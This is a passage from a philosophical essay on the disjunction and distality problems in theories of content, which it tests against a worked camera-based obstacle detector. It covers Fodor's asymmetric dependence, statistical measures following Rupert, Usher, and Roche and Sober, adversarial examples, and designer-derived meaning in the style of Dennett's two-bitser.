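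A better reply for a detector is that it fires only when the network outputs "yes", so a technician who changes the stored value has not made it fire. This limits the relevant causes without mentioning meaning, but it does not exclude a faulty chip that makes the network itself output "yes". Excluding that case would require saying what counts as a fault, and the theory would again depend on normal conditions.

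Some causes that bypass the camera are not faults. Suppose a carmaker adds a radio receiver to the detector so that road crews can make it output "yes" with a transmitter when working around a bend. The transmitter would still work if the camera network stopped responding to obstacles. The third condition therefore fails, and the theory no longer implies that the symbol means "obstacle", although drivers and engineers would say its meaning has not changed. *Asymmetrical dependence between causal laws does not account for meaning* argues that there are cases of this general kind, in which the pattern of dependence implies that the meaning changes but robustness requires it to stay the same. It also argues that some asymmetric dependences have nothing to do with meaning.

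The transmitter resembles the glass of milk that makes someone think of a cow. Uslu discusses Aytekin and Sayan's objection that a horse on a dark night makes people think of a cow because it looks like one, whereas milk looks nothing like a cow. Breaking the link between cows and the thought would not obviously break the link between milk and the thought. Uslu answers that milk is historically related to cows, since there would be no cow's milk without them. Similarly, road crews carry transmitters only because there are obstacles on roads. But this too is a fact about how the link arose, and it does not make the transmitter stop working when the camera fails.

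### Things that no camera can tell apart

People once used the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, without being able to distinguish them. If jadeite had not made them say "jade", nephrite would not have either, and vice versa. The dependence is symmetric, so on Fodor's theory the word meant neither mineral. According to the Encyclopedia, the theory also rules out that the word meant jade in general. Breaking the word's link with jade would break its links with both minerals, but breaking its link with either mineral would also break its link with jade.

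Network B is in a similar position. On the theory, its symbol means neither "obstacle" nor "shadow", and by the same reasoning it does not mean "obstacle or shadow". This is odd, because the theory was supposed to fix the problem of a detector that seemed to mean too much, and it gives network B's symbol no meaning.

Fodor added the second condition, that the thing meant must have caused some occurrences of the symbol, partly to deal with things that people cannot tell apart. Boghossian describes a substance, ABC, that behaves exactly like water everywhere that humans could survive. If ABC exists only on Pluto, it has never made anyone say "water", so the condition excludes it. But if there are traces of ABC in rivers and lakes, it sometimes makes people say "water", so the condition does not exclude it. Boghossian thinks "water" would still not apply to ABC, just as "gold" does not apply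 to the iron pyrites in a sample of gold.

A comparable case for a detector is a foam rock painted so well that no camera could tell it from a real one. A car could drive through it safely, so it is not an obstacle. The second condition keeps foam rocks out of the symbol's content until one sets off the detector. No change to the network could make it respond to real rocks but not to foam ones, so from then on the symbol no longer means only real obstacles. Boghossian's argument relies partly on water being a natural kind, which obstacles are not, but it would be strange for the meaning of either "water" or the detector's symbol to change because of one unnoticed incident.

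### Whether the counterfactuals have answers

Putnam doubts that the dependence is asymmetric even in ordinary cases. Soldiers and people pretending to be soldiers both make others say "soldier". Fodor's theory requires it to be false that real soldiers would lose this effect if pretenders lost it. But as long as "soldier" means what it does, a good pretender will get people to use the word. The closest world in which pretenders fail may therefore be one where the word means something else, and there real soldiers would not make people say it either. Fodor could appeal to a world in which people always see through a disguise, but that world seems very far from the actual one.

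The dummy cars in the US braking tests raise the same problem, because their makers design them to look like cars to a car's sensors. As long as a camera network responds to cars, a good enough dummy will trigger it. The closest network that ignores all such dummies may also ignore cars. If so, a symbol called "car_ahead" would not mean "car" on Fodor's theory, however well the network worked on ordinary roads.

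Putnam also thinks that statements like "if cats didn't cause people to say 'cat', pictures of cats wouldn't either" have no clear truth value until someone says which situation they mean. Answering "one in which the word means something else" would be circular. The retraining tests avoid this because they specify exactly what the engineers change, but their results then depend on which change the engineers choose, as networks A and B showed.

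Fodor's account also depends on what counts as a cause. The camera's power supply contributes to every firing of the detector. If it did not, obstacles would never set the detector off, but if obstacles never set it off, the power supply would still contribute to its firings at other things. The link between obstacles and firings therefore depends asymmetrically on the link between the power supply and firings, and "obstacle_ahead" would mean that the power is on. Putnam makes the same point about the past behaviour of English speakers, without which nobody would say "cat". Fodor can avoid this result by using the everyday notion of a cause, which treats the power supply as only a background condition. But what counts as background depends on people's interests. When a pressure cooker explodes, people blame the stuck valve and not the absence of a hole elsewhere in the pot. An engineer looking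 for a loose wire, however, would say that the power supply caused the detector to fire. Putnam concludes that Fodor's notion of a cause already contains the aboutness it was supposed to explain, because people must be able to think about something to be interested in it.

If this objection were right, it would apply to much of science, since geologists and engineers also distinguish causes from background conditions. Fodor took their practice as sufficient reason to use the notion in philosophy. This is a fair defence of the word "cause", but it does not establish whether a change to a detector's weights counts as small.

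### Whether meaning explains the dependence

Even if the dependence is real, one can ask why it exists. A pattern of activity in the brain should have many possible causes, so it would be surprising if foxes could produce the pattern for "dog" only because dogs can. The natural explanation, according to the Encyclopedia, is that the pattern means "dog" and people associate foxes with dogs. But then the meaning explains the dependence, so the dependence cannot also create the meaning.

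The dependence in network A can be explained without assuming that the symbol already means something. Training fitted the weights to the labels, and shadows trigger the network because they share some features with the pictures labelled "obstacle". The objection is therefore weaker for a detector than for a person, but it does not disappear, because the annotators who chose the labels already knew what "obstacle" meant. Fodor could reply that his conditions do not mention annotators, and that a network with the same weights would satisfy the conditions even if the labels had come about by chance.

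Cummins would not accept this as an explanation of meaning. Suppose we define caloric, the fluid that people once identified with heat, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove. This definition picks something out without circularity but doesn't explain what it is. Similarly, a theory of content that avoids words such as "meaning" still doesn't explain meaning if we can understand why its conditions hold only by appealing to meaning.

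Fodor's account relies on present dispositions, and every retraining test gives the same result for the braking car and the car that uses the same network to control its headlights. If "obstacle_ahead" means "obstacle" in the braking car, then "lights_needed" also means "obstacle" in the other car, and its firings at shadows are false, which the second company's engineers would deny.

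## Statistical theories of content, and the choice between object and image

Fodor's theory ignores how often each thing sets off the detector. Several other philosophers and cognitive scientists used these frequencies but dropped Dretske's requirement of a probability of 1. On their theories, a symbol means whichever candidate does best in a statistical comparison, even if its score is far from perfect. The symbol can be false because it sometimes occurs when that candidate is absent.

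### Rupert's success rates

In *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, Rupert (1999) proposes that a mental term refers to the kind of thing with the highest success rate for that term. The success rate of horses for the mental term "horse" is the number of times horses have made a person think "horse", divided by the number of times horses have made the person think anything. It could be 99% even if horses cause only 5% of the person's "horse" thoughts and conversation causes most of the rest. A cow on a dark night may make someone think "horse", but cows usually make people think "cow", so their success rate for "horse" is low. Rupert intends this rule only for simple terms whose reference does not depend on the thinker's intentions.

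For the worked detector, the rule's result depends on whether the "no" output counts as a symbol. If it does not, the detector has only one symbol. Obstacles have caused that symbol 950 times and no other symbol, so their success rate is 950/950, or 100%. Shadows and bags also score 100%. Rupert allows a term to refer to several kinds if their rates are roughly equal and well above the rest, so the symbol would mean "obstacle, shadow or bag". If "no" is also a symbol, the success rate of X is P(fires | X), the share of encounters with X in which the detector fires. The rate is 95% for obstacles, 60% for bags and 20% for shadows, so the symbol would mean "obstacle".

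Rupert compares only natural kinds, and accepts that the theory could not solve the disjunction problem without this restriction. Suppose the 200 shadows that set off the detector are exactly the ones with sharp edges. "Sharp-edged shadow" then has a firing rate of 100%, which is higher than the rate for "obstacle". Even "obstacle or sharp-edged shadow" has a higher rate than "obstacle", with 1,150 firings in 1,200 encounters, or 96%. Rupert excludes such candidates because no natural science has a use for them. Rupert's examples of groups that are not natural kinds include all the solid objects that have ever shattered a car's windscreen.

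The restriction that removes sharp-edged shadows seems to remove obstacles too, since they are not a natural kind either. Rupert does treat "object" as a natural kind, because physicists study how matter becomes solid or liquid. Obstacles and bags together have a firing rate of 89%. If "object" is the best candidate left, the symbol means that an object is ahead, and its firings are true at bags and false at shadows. That meaning is close to the definition of an obstacle that some driving datasets use. But a particular natural kind, such as deer, might have a higher firing rate, and the symbol would then mean that kind instead.

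### Information as a comparison

The psychologist Marius Usher and the philosopher Chris Eliasmith compare candidates by how much information they share with the symbol. According to Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, as measured by mutual information. In Usher's sense, the mutual information between a firing and X is

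log₂ [P(fires | X) / P(fires)] = log₂ [P(X | fires) / P(X)].

Usher's measure is the change in bits from Scarantino's theory, which was largest for obstacles. Unlike Scarantino, Usher takes the symbol to mean whichever candidate has the largest change. P(fires) is the same for every candidate, so this measure always ranks candidates in the same order as their firing rates.

Frequent false alarms are compatible with this theory. *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* (Usher, 2004) gives the example of a vulnerable animal whose brain signals danger much more often than danger is present. The signal can still mean danger if nothing else is as likely to produce it. Usher regards such errors as a normal part of noisy classification rather than as malfunctions. This view suits detectors, because engineers accept some false alarms when they set a detector's threshold.

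Eliasmith (2005) calls a similar idea the statistical dependence hypothesis. Artiga and Sebastián report in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that Eliasmith looks for the set of causes with the highest statistical dependence on the neural response "under all stimulus conditions". An engineer who applied this to a detector would need to test it in more than one kind of weather.

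For the camera's symbol to mean "obstacle", Usher's theory also requires an obstacle to be more probable given that symbol than given any other. The symbol easily meets this condition when the only alternative is "no", since an obstacle has a probability of 0.75 after a firing and 0.006 after silence. But suppose the carmaker adds a radar with its own symbol, and 90% of the radar's firings are at obstacles. The camera's symbol then stops meaning "obstacle", although the camera itself hasn't changed. Artiga and Sebastián make the same objection about brains, where one network for sight and another for hearing can both represent the path of a moving object.

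### Four measures and three meanings

The choice of measure matters a great deal. In the table below, the firing rate is P(fires | X), and the share of firings is P(X | fires). The rise is P(X | fires) − P(X), or how much a firing increases the probability of X. The last column gives the Pearson correlation, the usual measure of correlation in statistics:

r = [P(X and fires) − P(X)P(fires)] / √[P(X)P(not X)P(fires)P(does not fire)].

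For obstacles, this is (0.095 − 0.0127) / √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.127 × 0.873), or 0.82.

| Candidate | Firing rate | Share of firings | Rise | Correlation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Obstacle | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Obstacle or bag | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Obstacle or shadow | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Obstacle, shadow or bag | 0.58 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Obstacle in daylight | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

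Leaving aside the last row for now, the firing rate gives "obstacle" as the content, the share of firings and the rise both give the full disjunction, and the correlation gives "obstacle or bag".

The firing rate of a disjunction of separate causes is a weighted average of their individual firing rates, so it can never exceed the highest of them. Increases in probability, by contrast, add up across separate causes. A firing raises the probability of an obstacle by 0.65, of a shadow by 0.06 and of a bag by 0.07, so it raises the probability of the disjunction by 0.78. Adding any cause that a firing makes more probable therefore increases the total. A candidate's correlation with firing is lower when the detector fires in encounters the candidate does not cover, and when it does not fire in encounters the candidate covers. Adding bags raises the correlation because most of them set off the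 detector, but adding shadows lowers it because most of them do not.

An engineer who chose the firing rate because it gives the expected answer would be using the symbol's meaning to select the measure that was supposed to establish that meaning. The correlation is at least as defensible a measure of how closely a symbol and a condition are associated, and by that measure the firings at bags are true.

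Roche and Sober's easy test has two incompatible conditions, X and Y, and the symbol must mean X, Y or "X or Y". The worked detector allows more candidates because it has three causes, which makes several disjunctions possible, and because the last row of the table adds a candidate that covers only part of X.

### Contents that are too narrow

Once "obstacle in daylight" is a candidate, it has the highest firing rate, 0.99. The 160 firings at dusk would then be false, as they could be on Fodor's theory. The averaging that excludes shadows also causes this, because if some obstacles set off the detector more reliably than others, the more reliable group always has a higher firing rate than obstacles as a whole. One could narrow the candidate further, to "large obstacle in daylight" and then "large, dark obstacle in daylight", until it covered only things that always set off the detector.

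Rupert discusses a similar problem with "stereotypical tigers", which make people think "tiger" more reliably than other tigers do. One reply is that stereotypical tigers are not a natural kind. Another is that if stereotypical tigers and tigers in general both have success rates near the highest, the term refers to both groups, and so to all tigers. Similarly, a detector's output might refer to all obstacles, since "obstacle in daylight" and "obstacle" have success rates of 0.99 and 0.95. Rupert also suggests that if neither reply works, it is unclear why psychology would need the term to cover every tiger. That is harder to accept for a detector, since a car should also brake for obstacles at dusk.

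Artiga and Sebastián object that combining candidates with similar scores fails to distinguish a symbol with two meanings from one that is regularly wrong. Their example is the drone fly, a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee. Suppose a predator's brain state responds to 60% of bees and 60% of drone flies. Combining the two gives the content "bee or drone fly", and if bees evolve to look a little less like typical bees, the content could become "drone fly" alone. But the predator avoids whatever produces this state, which makes sense only if the state means something like "bee" or "dangerous animal". A detector whose symbol is "car_ahead" could have the same problem, because a well-made dummy car might set it off more reliably than real cars do.

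Artiga and Sebastián also object that these theories would let someone change the content of an animal's mental state by killing some bees. This objection is stronger against measures that use the share of firings than against those that use the firing rate. If shadows became twice as common, the share of firings at obstacles would fall from 0.75 to 0.65, but the firing rate for obstacles would stay at 0.95. But the firing rate depends on the mixture of obstacles, and would fall to 0.89 if half of them appeared at dusk rather than a fifth.

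### Object or image

All the candidates so far are things on the road, but a crate sets off the detector only by way of an image on the sensor. The distality problem is to explain why the symbol means "obstacle" and not "obstacle-like image", even though the detector responds to both. The problem arises for all the senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who hears a dog and has a thought about the dog, not about its sound or the vibration of the listener's eardrum, and this too needs explaining.

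If the symbol meant "obstacle-like image", the firing at the tree's shadow would be true, because the shadow did produce such an image. So would every other false alarm in the table. Like "obstacle, shadow or bag", this content makes the false alarms true, but it contains no "or", so we cannot dismiss it as an artificial list.

Suppose that 1,283 of the 10,000 encounters produce an obstacle-like image. Obstacles produce 960 of these images, shadows 202 and bags 121. The network fires at 99% of them, whatever produced them, and never fires at any other image. These figures fit the original table, and they make the image a better candidate than the obstacle on every measure:

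| Candidate | Firing rate | Share of firings | Rise | Correlation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Obstacle | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Obstacle-like image | 0.99 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

### Why the nearer cause does better

This result does not depend on the particular numbers. It follows from screening-off, a relation between three conditions. The image screens off the obstacle from the firing if, once we know whether the image is obstacle-like, learning whether there is an obstacle does not change the probability of a firing:

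P(fires | image and obstacle) = P(fires | image)

P(fires | no such image, and obstacle) = P(fires | no such image)

Screening-off is plausible for a camera detector because the network receives only pixels, so an obstacle can affect the output only by affecting the image. Screening-off holds exactly when the image is specified by its full grid of pixels, but it is an assumption when the image is described more loosely, such as "obstacle-like image".

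The argument then has four steps.

1. An obstacle produces an obstacle-like image in 96% of cases and some other image in 4%.
2. The firing rate for obstacles is therefore an average of two rates, one for obstacles with an obstacle-like image and one for obstacles without.
3. By screening-off, these are simply the firing rates of the two kinds of image, 0.99 and 0. The average is 0.96 × 0.99 + 0.04 × 0, or 0.95.
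4. An average of 0.99 and 0 is below 0.99 unless all the weight falls on 0.99. The obstacle therefore has a lower firing rate than the image unless every obstacle produces an obstacle-like image, and in that case they tie.

A better camera could bring obstacles closer to the image's score, but they could never overtake it. Roche and Sober use a more general result to show that the same is true of how much each cause raises the probability of a firing:

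P(fires | obstacle) − P(fires) = {[P(image | obstacle) − P(image)] / [1 − P(image)]} × [P(fires | image) − P(fires)].

With the figures above, the right-hand side is about 0.954 × 0.863 = 0.823, which matches 0.95 − 0.127. The fraction in curly brackets is below 1 unless obstacles always produce the image, so an obstacle normally raises the probability of firing by less than the image does.

Artiga and Sebastián had already made this objection about the brain area that responds to faces. They claimed that its activity probably correlates even better with earlier activity in the visual system, or with things that look like faces, than with faces. Roche and Sober point out that Artiga and Sebastián only asserted this, and they provide a proof.

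### Eight theories and 240 hybrids

Roche and Sober apply both problems to eight simple theories of content, two of which are equivalent. The probabilities in these theories, like the frequencies in the table, have to be objective rather than degrees of belief, since beliefs already have content. A theory can handle the disjunction problem if it passes their easy test. It can handle the distality problem if it picks the middle of three links in a causal chain in at least one possible case. For the detector, the chain might run from an overloaded lorry to the crate it drops and then to the image of the crate.

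The second column below applies each theory to the worked detector, with obstacles, shadows, bags and their disjunctions as the candidates. The other columns give Roche and Sober's general results.

| The symbol means X if and only if | Worked detector | Can handle disjunction | Can handle distality |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's share of firings is 1 | Full disjunction | No | No |
| X's firing rate is 1 | Nothing | Yes | No |
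| A firing makes X more probable (equivalently, X makes a firing more probable) | Every candidate | Yes | No |
| X has the highest share of firings | Full disjunction | No | Yes |
| X has the highest firing rate | "Obstacle" | Yes | No |
| A firing raises X's probability the most | Full disjunction | Yes | No |
| X raises the probability of a firing the most | "Obstacle" | Yes | No |

No theory in the table can handle both, which Roche and Sober call the hard problem.

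A theory can pass their disjunction test without solving the disjunction problem. The theory that looks for the largest rise in X's probability passes, but still picks the full disjunction for the worked detector. It passes because the symbol can lower Y's probability, as in a case Roche and Sober construct where it falls from 0.65 to 0.22. But the detector's firing raises the probability of both shadows and bags. A theory can also pass and leave the symbol's meaning open. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, note that misrepresentation is obviously possible if a belief's content is whatever correlates positively with it. Obstacles, shadows and bags all correlate positively with the detector's firing, so this theory does not settle which of them the firing represents.

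On the theory that can handle distality, a symbol's content is whatever is present in the highest share of its firings. In Roche and Sober's example, the object has a probability of 0.68 given the symbol and the nearer cause only 0.63. This is possible because the symbol sometimes occurs without the nearer cause, and the object is more common than the nearer cause. The object cannot be more probable than the nearer cause for the worked detector, which fires only at obstacle-like images. Even if obstacles produce so many different images that any single one is much less probable than an obstacle, given a firing, the disjunction of all those images may still be more probable. The theory also fails the disjunction test, because "X or Y" is always at least as probable as X.

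Roche and Sober prove that no hybrid of the seven theories can handle both problems. The theories can form 120 combinations of two or more, and joining the conditions in each with either "and" or "or" gives 240 hybrids. A hybrid that uses "and" can pick X only if X meets every condition, so any problem that keeps X from meeting one of them remains, while a hybrid that uses "or" can exclude a rival only if the rival fails every condition.

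### Attempts to repair the statistical theories

One of the three responses Roche and Sober consider is to make the theories less ambitious. A theory that states only a sufficient condition for meaning X cannot rule out any rival meaning, so it solves neither problem. If the theories state only necessary conditions, each one passes and fails the same tests as before.

Another response is to use a different statistic. The Pearson correlation can handle the disjunction problem, but Roche and Sober prove that it always ranks the nearer cause higher. Standard mutual information, which is an average over all possible outcomes rather than the value for a single pair, also favors the nearer cause. This follows from the data processing inequality, by which no step in a causal chain can add information about where the chain began. In the example, knowing whether there is an obstacle provides 0.32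 bits about whether the detector fires, and knowing whether the image is obstacle-like provides 0.54.

The most promising response is to measure the rise in probability differently. Roche and Sober find that a theory can handle both problems if it takes the content to be the X with the largest value of P(X | fires)² − P(X)². They admit that this measure looks strange and ask why the probabilities should be squared rather than cubed. It also fails a stricter test in which X and Y each make the symbol more probable, a condition that obstacles, shadows and bags all meet. In the worked detector example, the measure gives 0.55 for "obstacle", 0.95 for the full disjunction and 0.98 for "obstacle-like image". Roche and Sober still think that purely statistical theories deserve more work, since they have examined only some of the possible ones. But nobody has yet given a reason, independent of the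 desired answer, for choosing a measure that scores "obstacle" highest.

A theory could instead exclude images from the comparison. Eliasmith does this by requiring that no internal computation link the thing represented to the symbol. For a car, this would exclude everything from the pixel values onwards, but not the pattern of light at the lens. Artiga and Sebastián object that the requirement still admits things outside the head that look like the object, and that it excludes too much, because some brain states represent other states of the brain or body. Cars have similar symbols, such as a warning that the camera is overheating, which a theory should count as being about the camera.

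The restriction to natural kinds has the same difficulty. Photons and patterns of neural activity remain candidate contents if they are natural kinds, and if they are not, Rupert's theory implies that no simple term can represent them.

### Sensory projections and Fodor's theory

Theories that do not rely on frequencies also have to explain why the content is the object rather than its image. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that appealing to normal conditions does not help, because a dog seen in good light still affects the viewer through a projection on the retina. Likewise, in good light the detector fires because of both the crate and the crate's image.

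Fodor discussed the problem in 1990 because it is especially awkward for asymmetric dependence. If obstacle-like images did not set off the detector, obstacles would not either. But if obstacles stopped producing such images, a stored test picture would still set it off. The detector's link with obstacles therefore seems to depend on its link with images, and not the other way round, so the symbol should mean "obstacle-like image".

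One possible reply is that obstacles do not need any particular image to set off the network. If engineers trained it to ignore one picture of a crate, crates would still set it off from other angles. In a person with the right background beliefs, almost any image could lead to the thought "obstacle". The collection of such images is therefore open-ended, and it is hard to believe that the thought means the whole collection.

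This reply is weaker for a detector. Once engineers freeze the network's weights, an exact set of pixel grids makes it output "yes". The set is enormous but finite, and a computer can check whether any image belongs to it. If the images in the set no longer made the network fire, no obstacle would either. Fodor would need a reason to reject the set as a possible meaning, and the lack of a short English description does not seem to be enough.

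### What similar networks have in common

Machine learning researchers often compare the internal encodings of different networks. Landau and Keren examine a prominent claim based on such comparisons, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues, who proposed it in 2024, found that as models grow larger and better, their encodings become more alike, even when one model processes images and another text. They suggested that the models are converging on the structure of a single underlying reality.

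The evidence comes from a measure called kernel alignment. Researchers calculate how similarly each network encodes each pair of inputs, and two networks are aligned if they encode the same pairs similarly. Landau and Keren argue that alignment cannot show what either network represents, because a network's internal state may vary with many objects, nearer causes and background conditions at once.

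Suppose two detector networks both encode a crate much like a deer and also much like a sharp-edged shadow. The networks could be perfectly aligned whether their symbols meant "obstacle", "obstacle or shadow" or "dark edge in the image". They could even be aligned while both making the same mistake.

Alignment can also be accidental. According to Landau and Keren, Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved that larger models offer more opportunities for spurious correlation. When they corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, although some local ones remained. Landau and Keren conclude that researchers need to examine what an internal state does for the rest of the system.

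Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, infers more from internal structure. Lässig trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, shuffled their ten output neurons, and tried to identify each neuron's digit from the similarities between the neurons' connection weights. The method compared each network with an average of five networks whose output neurons were in a known order. It was right every time for networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons during training, and 38% of the time for ordinary networks, compared with 10% for guessing.

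This result does not help with the detector. With only two output neurons, the method did no better than chance, because the similarity between two neurons is the same in both directions. A detector whose only outputs are "yes" and "no" has the same limitation. The method also needs reference networks whose outputs someone has already interpreted. It can match a neuron to the digit 3, but it cannot show whether the neuron represents the digit or an image with a certain shape.

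### Do adversarial errors favour the image?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a network give the wrong answer, often an ordinary picture altered in ways people cannot see. Such examples might seem to show that a detector's symbol is about the image rather than the object. If an attacker alters a few pixels in a picture of an empty road and the detector fires, it has responded to a change in the image even though the road is still empty.

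One early explanation of adversarial examples was that networks are too sensitive to fine details, so removing noise from an image or rotating it should defeat the attack. Buckner, in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, says this worked against some early attacks, such as a subtly altered picture of a panda that a network classified as a gibbon. But researchers then found nonsense images, and apparently meaningless swatches added to normal pictures, that overcame these defences and could also fool systems in the real world.

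Buckner (2020) reviews evidence for a different explanation, which is that networks detect features in these images that are useful for prediction but unintelligible to people. Suppose photographs of obstacles usually contain a faint texture, including photographs the network has never processed. A network that relies on the texture has learned something real about such photographs. Buckner thinks we need a theory of artefacts to decide whether features like this are informative about the world or result from how networks process images.

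When an attacker adds the texture to a picture of an empty road and the detector fires, the symbol may mean "texture" and be true. Or it may mean "obstacle", and the network has used the texture as misleading evidence. The network would give the same output for every picture in either case, so adversarial examples can reveal which features it uses, but they do not show that the symbol is about them. Similarly, people recognise a friend by the friend's face, and someone in a good mask can fool them, but their thoughts are still about the friend.

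Adversarial examples are a more serious problem for theories that use the firing rate. An attacker could design a swatch that sets off the detector 999 times in 1,000 when it lies on the road. That is higher than the rate for obstacles, so if the swatch is an admissible candidate, the symbol means "swatch", and making the attack more reliable has turned a false alarm into a true report.

Facchin (2021), in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, uses adversarial examples to argue against the deflationary account of representation, which Egan defends. On that account, scientific explanations of how a system computes need only mathematical contents, which are a function's inputs and outputs. Facchin argues that these contents cannot by themselves explain why networks misclassify adversarial examples. This is plausible for the detector. Given the altered pixels, the network's function has the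 value 1, and the network outputs 1, which is mathematically correct. The output is a mistake only if it is supposed to be about the road. If Facchin is right, an explanation of the error has to mention the object, but that leaves open which fact about the network makes its symbol about the object.

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that we have no good general reason to think that a network's individual units, layers or weights represent particular aspects of the world. A unit in the detector that responds to the faint texture does not necessarily represent texture. Duede is more confident that a network's inputs and outputs represent things, because people take their values to stand for states of a particular system. On this view, the detector's output is about the road because engineers interpret it that way, not because of how often obstacles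 set it off.

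## Meaning set by designers or by use

Duede holds that the output is about the road because engineers interpret it that way, and most engineers would probably agree. The symbol means "obstacle" because its makers chose it to report obstacles, so a shadow that sets it off causes an error. On this view the symbol has derived meaning, like a road sign, and the disjunction problem does not arise.

### Jobs that people assign

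Dretske accepted something similar for instruments. In *Aspects of Cognitive Representation* (1984), he described a representational system as one whose function is to indicate how things stand with something else. A tachometer's function is to indicate how fast an engine is turning, and a doorbell's is to indicate whether someone is pressing the button.

In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske sorted representational systems by where their functions come from. Scaruffi summarises the division in *The Nature of Consciousness*. Type I systems, such as maps and codes, use symbols that have no power of their own to represent anything. Type II systems, such as gauges, causally depend on what they indicate, but people still give them their functions. Type III systems are natural and have functions that nobody assigned.

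The detector is like a gauge in that its output needs a causal link to what it represents. A company could not turn a random number generator into an obstacle detector by naming its output "obstacle_ahead". By contrast, someone describing an accident over dinner can let a salt cellar stand for a car without any causal link between the two.

Feser (2010) uses Dretske's doorbell to show where error comes from in such devices. If a fault makes the bell ring when nobody is at the door, the ring's natural meaning is only that current is flowing in the circuit. We can count it as a false report that someone pressed the button, but only because of what we use doorbells for. Similarly, when the detector fires at a shadow, the firing's natural meaning is at most that an obstacle, a shadow or a bag is ahead. It counts as a false report of an obstacle because of the detector's purpose.

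This is hard to combine with Dretske's notion of indication. As Stich explains it, an indicator occurs only when the thing it indicates occurs, so the detector does not indicate obstacles on the open road. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, describes how, on Dretske's theory, an animal's internal indicators acquire the function of indicating whatever they already indicate. If the same rule held for instruments, the makers could give the detector only the job of indicating that an obstacle, a shadow or a bag is present. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to get representation by combining correlation with function fails. The makers of a device can drop the rule, though, since people often give machines jobs that the machines do badly.

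### A coin machine in Panama

The best-known example of derived meaning in a detector is the "two-bitser", a vending machine's coin tester that Dennett (1988) discusses in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*. American engineers built it to accept US quarters. A quarter normally puts the tester into a physical state that Dennett labels Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Some worthless metal slugs also put the tester into state Q, and the tester sometimes rejects a good quarter.

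Someone then installs the machine in Panama, where the local quarter-balboa has the same weight, thickness, diameter and composition as a US quarter. People can easily tell the coins apart by the writing on them, but the tester cannot. In Dennett's story the Panamanian owner wants balboas, so the machine's mistakes change:

| What someone inserts | The tester's response | In the United States | In Panama |
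|---|---|---|---|
| US quarter | State Q | Correct | Mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | State Q | Mistake | Correct |
| Slug | State Q | Mistake | Mistake |
| US quarter | Rejects it | Mistake | Correct |

The machine is physically the same in Panama and would respond to each coin the same way in either country. According to Dennett, only the shared intentions of its designers, builders, owners and users make it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters-or-slugs.

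The machine's designers and its new owner may disagree about what it is for. Suppose it spends a month in a Panamanian warehouse, where a worker tests it with a US quarter and it goes into state Q. This response is correct by the designers' standard but a mistake by the new owner's. Dennett grants that the machine's origin is one good reason to keep calling it a quarter detector. But he also holds that when the evidence supports more than one view of what a thing is for, there is no fact about which is right. The machine's response would then be neither definitely correct nor definitely mistaken.

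Dennett thought the same was true of people, and that no deeper facts fix what our thoughts mean. Fodor thought vending machines were irrelevant to his problem because their meaning is only derived. An engineer can accept Dennett's account of the machine without deciding whether it also applies to people.

### The same network in another vehicle

The detector's mistakes also change when it moves to another vehicle. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 obstacles in the worked example are branches that would damage a small car but not a truck, and that the detector fires at 95 of them. One company installs the network in a truck, and another uses it to control a car's headlights:

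| Where the network runs | What its users want it to report | Correct firings | False reports | Misses |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small car, for braking | Anything harmful to hit | 950 | 320 | 50 |
| Truck, for braking | Anything harmful to hit | 855 | 415 | 45 |
| Car, for headlights | Anything solid, dark or drifting | 1,270 | 0 | 930 |

The theories based only on what makes the network fire, and how often, could not distinguish the braking car from the headlight car. Derived meaning can, because the two companies want the same output for different purposes. It also gives the intuitive answer for the network trained on swapped labels. The makers wanted that network to detect obstacles, so its firings at shadows are false, even if its training went smoothly.

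The truck is a less clear case. Its makers still want the symbol to mean "obstacle", and one could say that the word has the same meaning in both vehicles but applies to different things, just as "too heavy to lift" applies to different things for different people. Either way, a firing at a branch is true in the small car and false in the truck.

Using the detector in a new country can raise questions that nobody considered when designing it. Suppose a carmaker exports the small car to a country where farmers dry grain on the road, and the detector fires at the heaps. Driving over them would ruin the crop but not damage the car. Local drivers are glad that the car brakes, but the designers had never heard of the practice and intended the symbol to report things that could cause a crash. The grain is like the US quarter in the warehouse.

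### Where a specification runs out

An example from Dennett suggests that the word "obstacle" may neither cover the grain nor exclude it until someone decides. A tribe uses the word "glug" for an invisible explosive gas in its marshes. All the gas its members have met is methane, but they know no chemistry, so nothing in their past behaviour shows whether "glug" means methane or any gaseous hydrocarbon. If a visitor shows them acetylene and they call it glug, Dennett doubts that there is a fact about whether they are wrong. Once they learn some chemistry, they will have to choose. Similarly, when the carmaker amends its specification to include grain, it decides what the symbol will mean from then on rather than discovering what it meant before.

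This vagueness affects only the borderline, and shadows are nowhere near it.

A more serious problem is that the people and programs involved may use different standards. For example, suppose a car is driving ahead in the same lane at the same speed. Annotators may label it an obstacle because it is a solid object in the lane, while the designers may want the symbol only for things the car behind is about to hit. The braking software responds to every firing, so it would brake for ordinary traffic. The annotators' standard shaped the network's weights and the designers' standard is in the specification, but neither alone seems to settle what the symbol means. Koslicki similarly objects to theories that classify artefacts by their makers' intentions, because those intentions are often less precise than the theories require.

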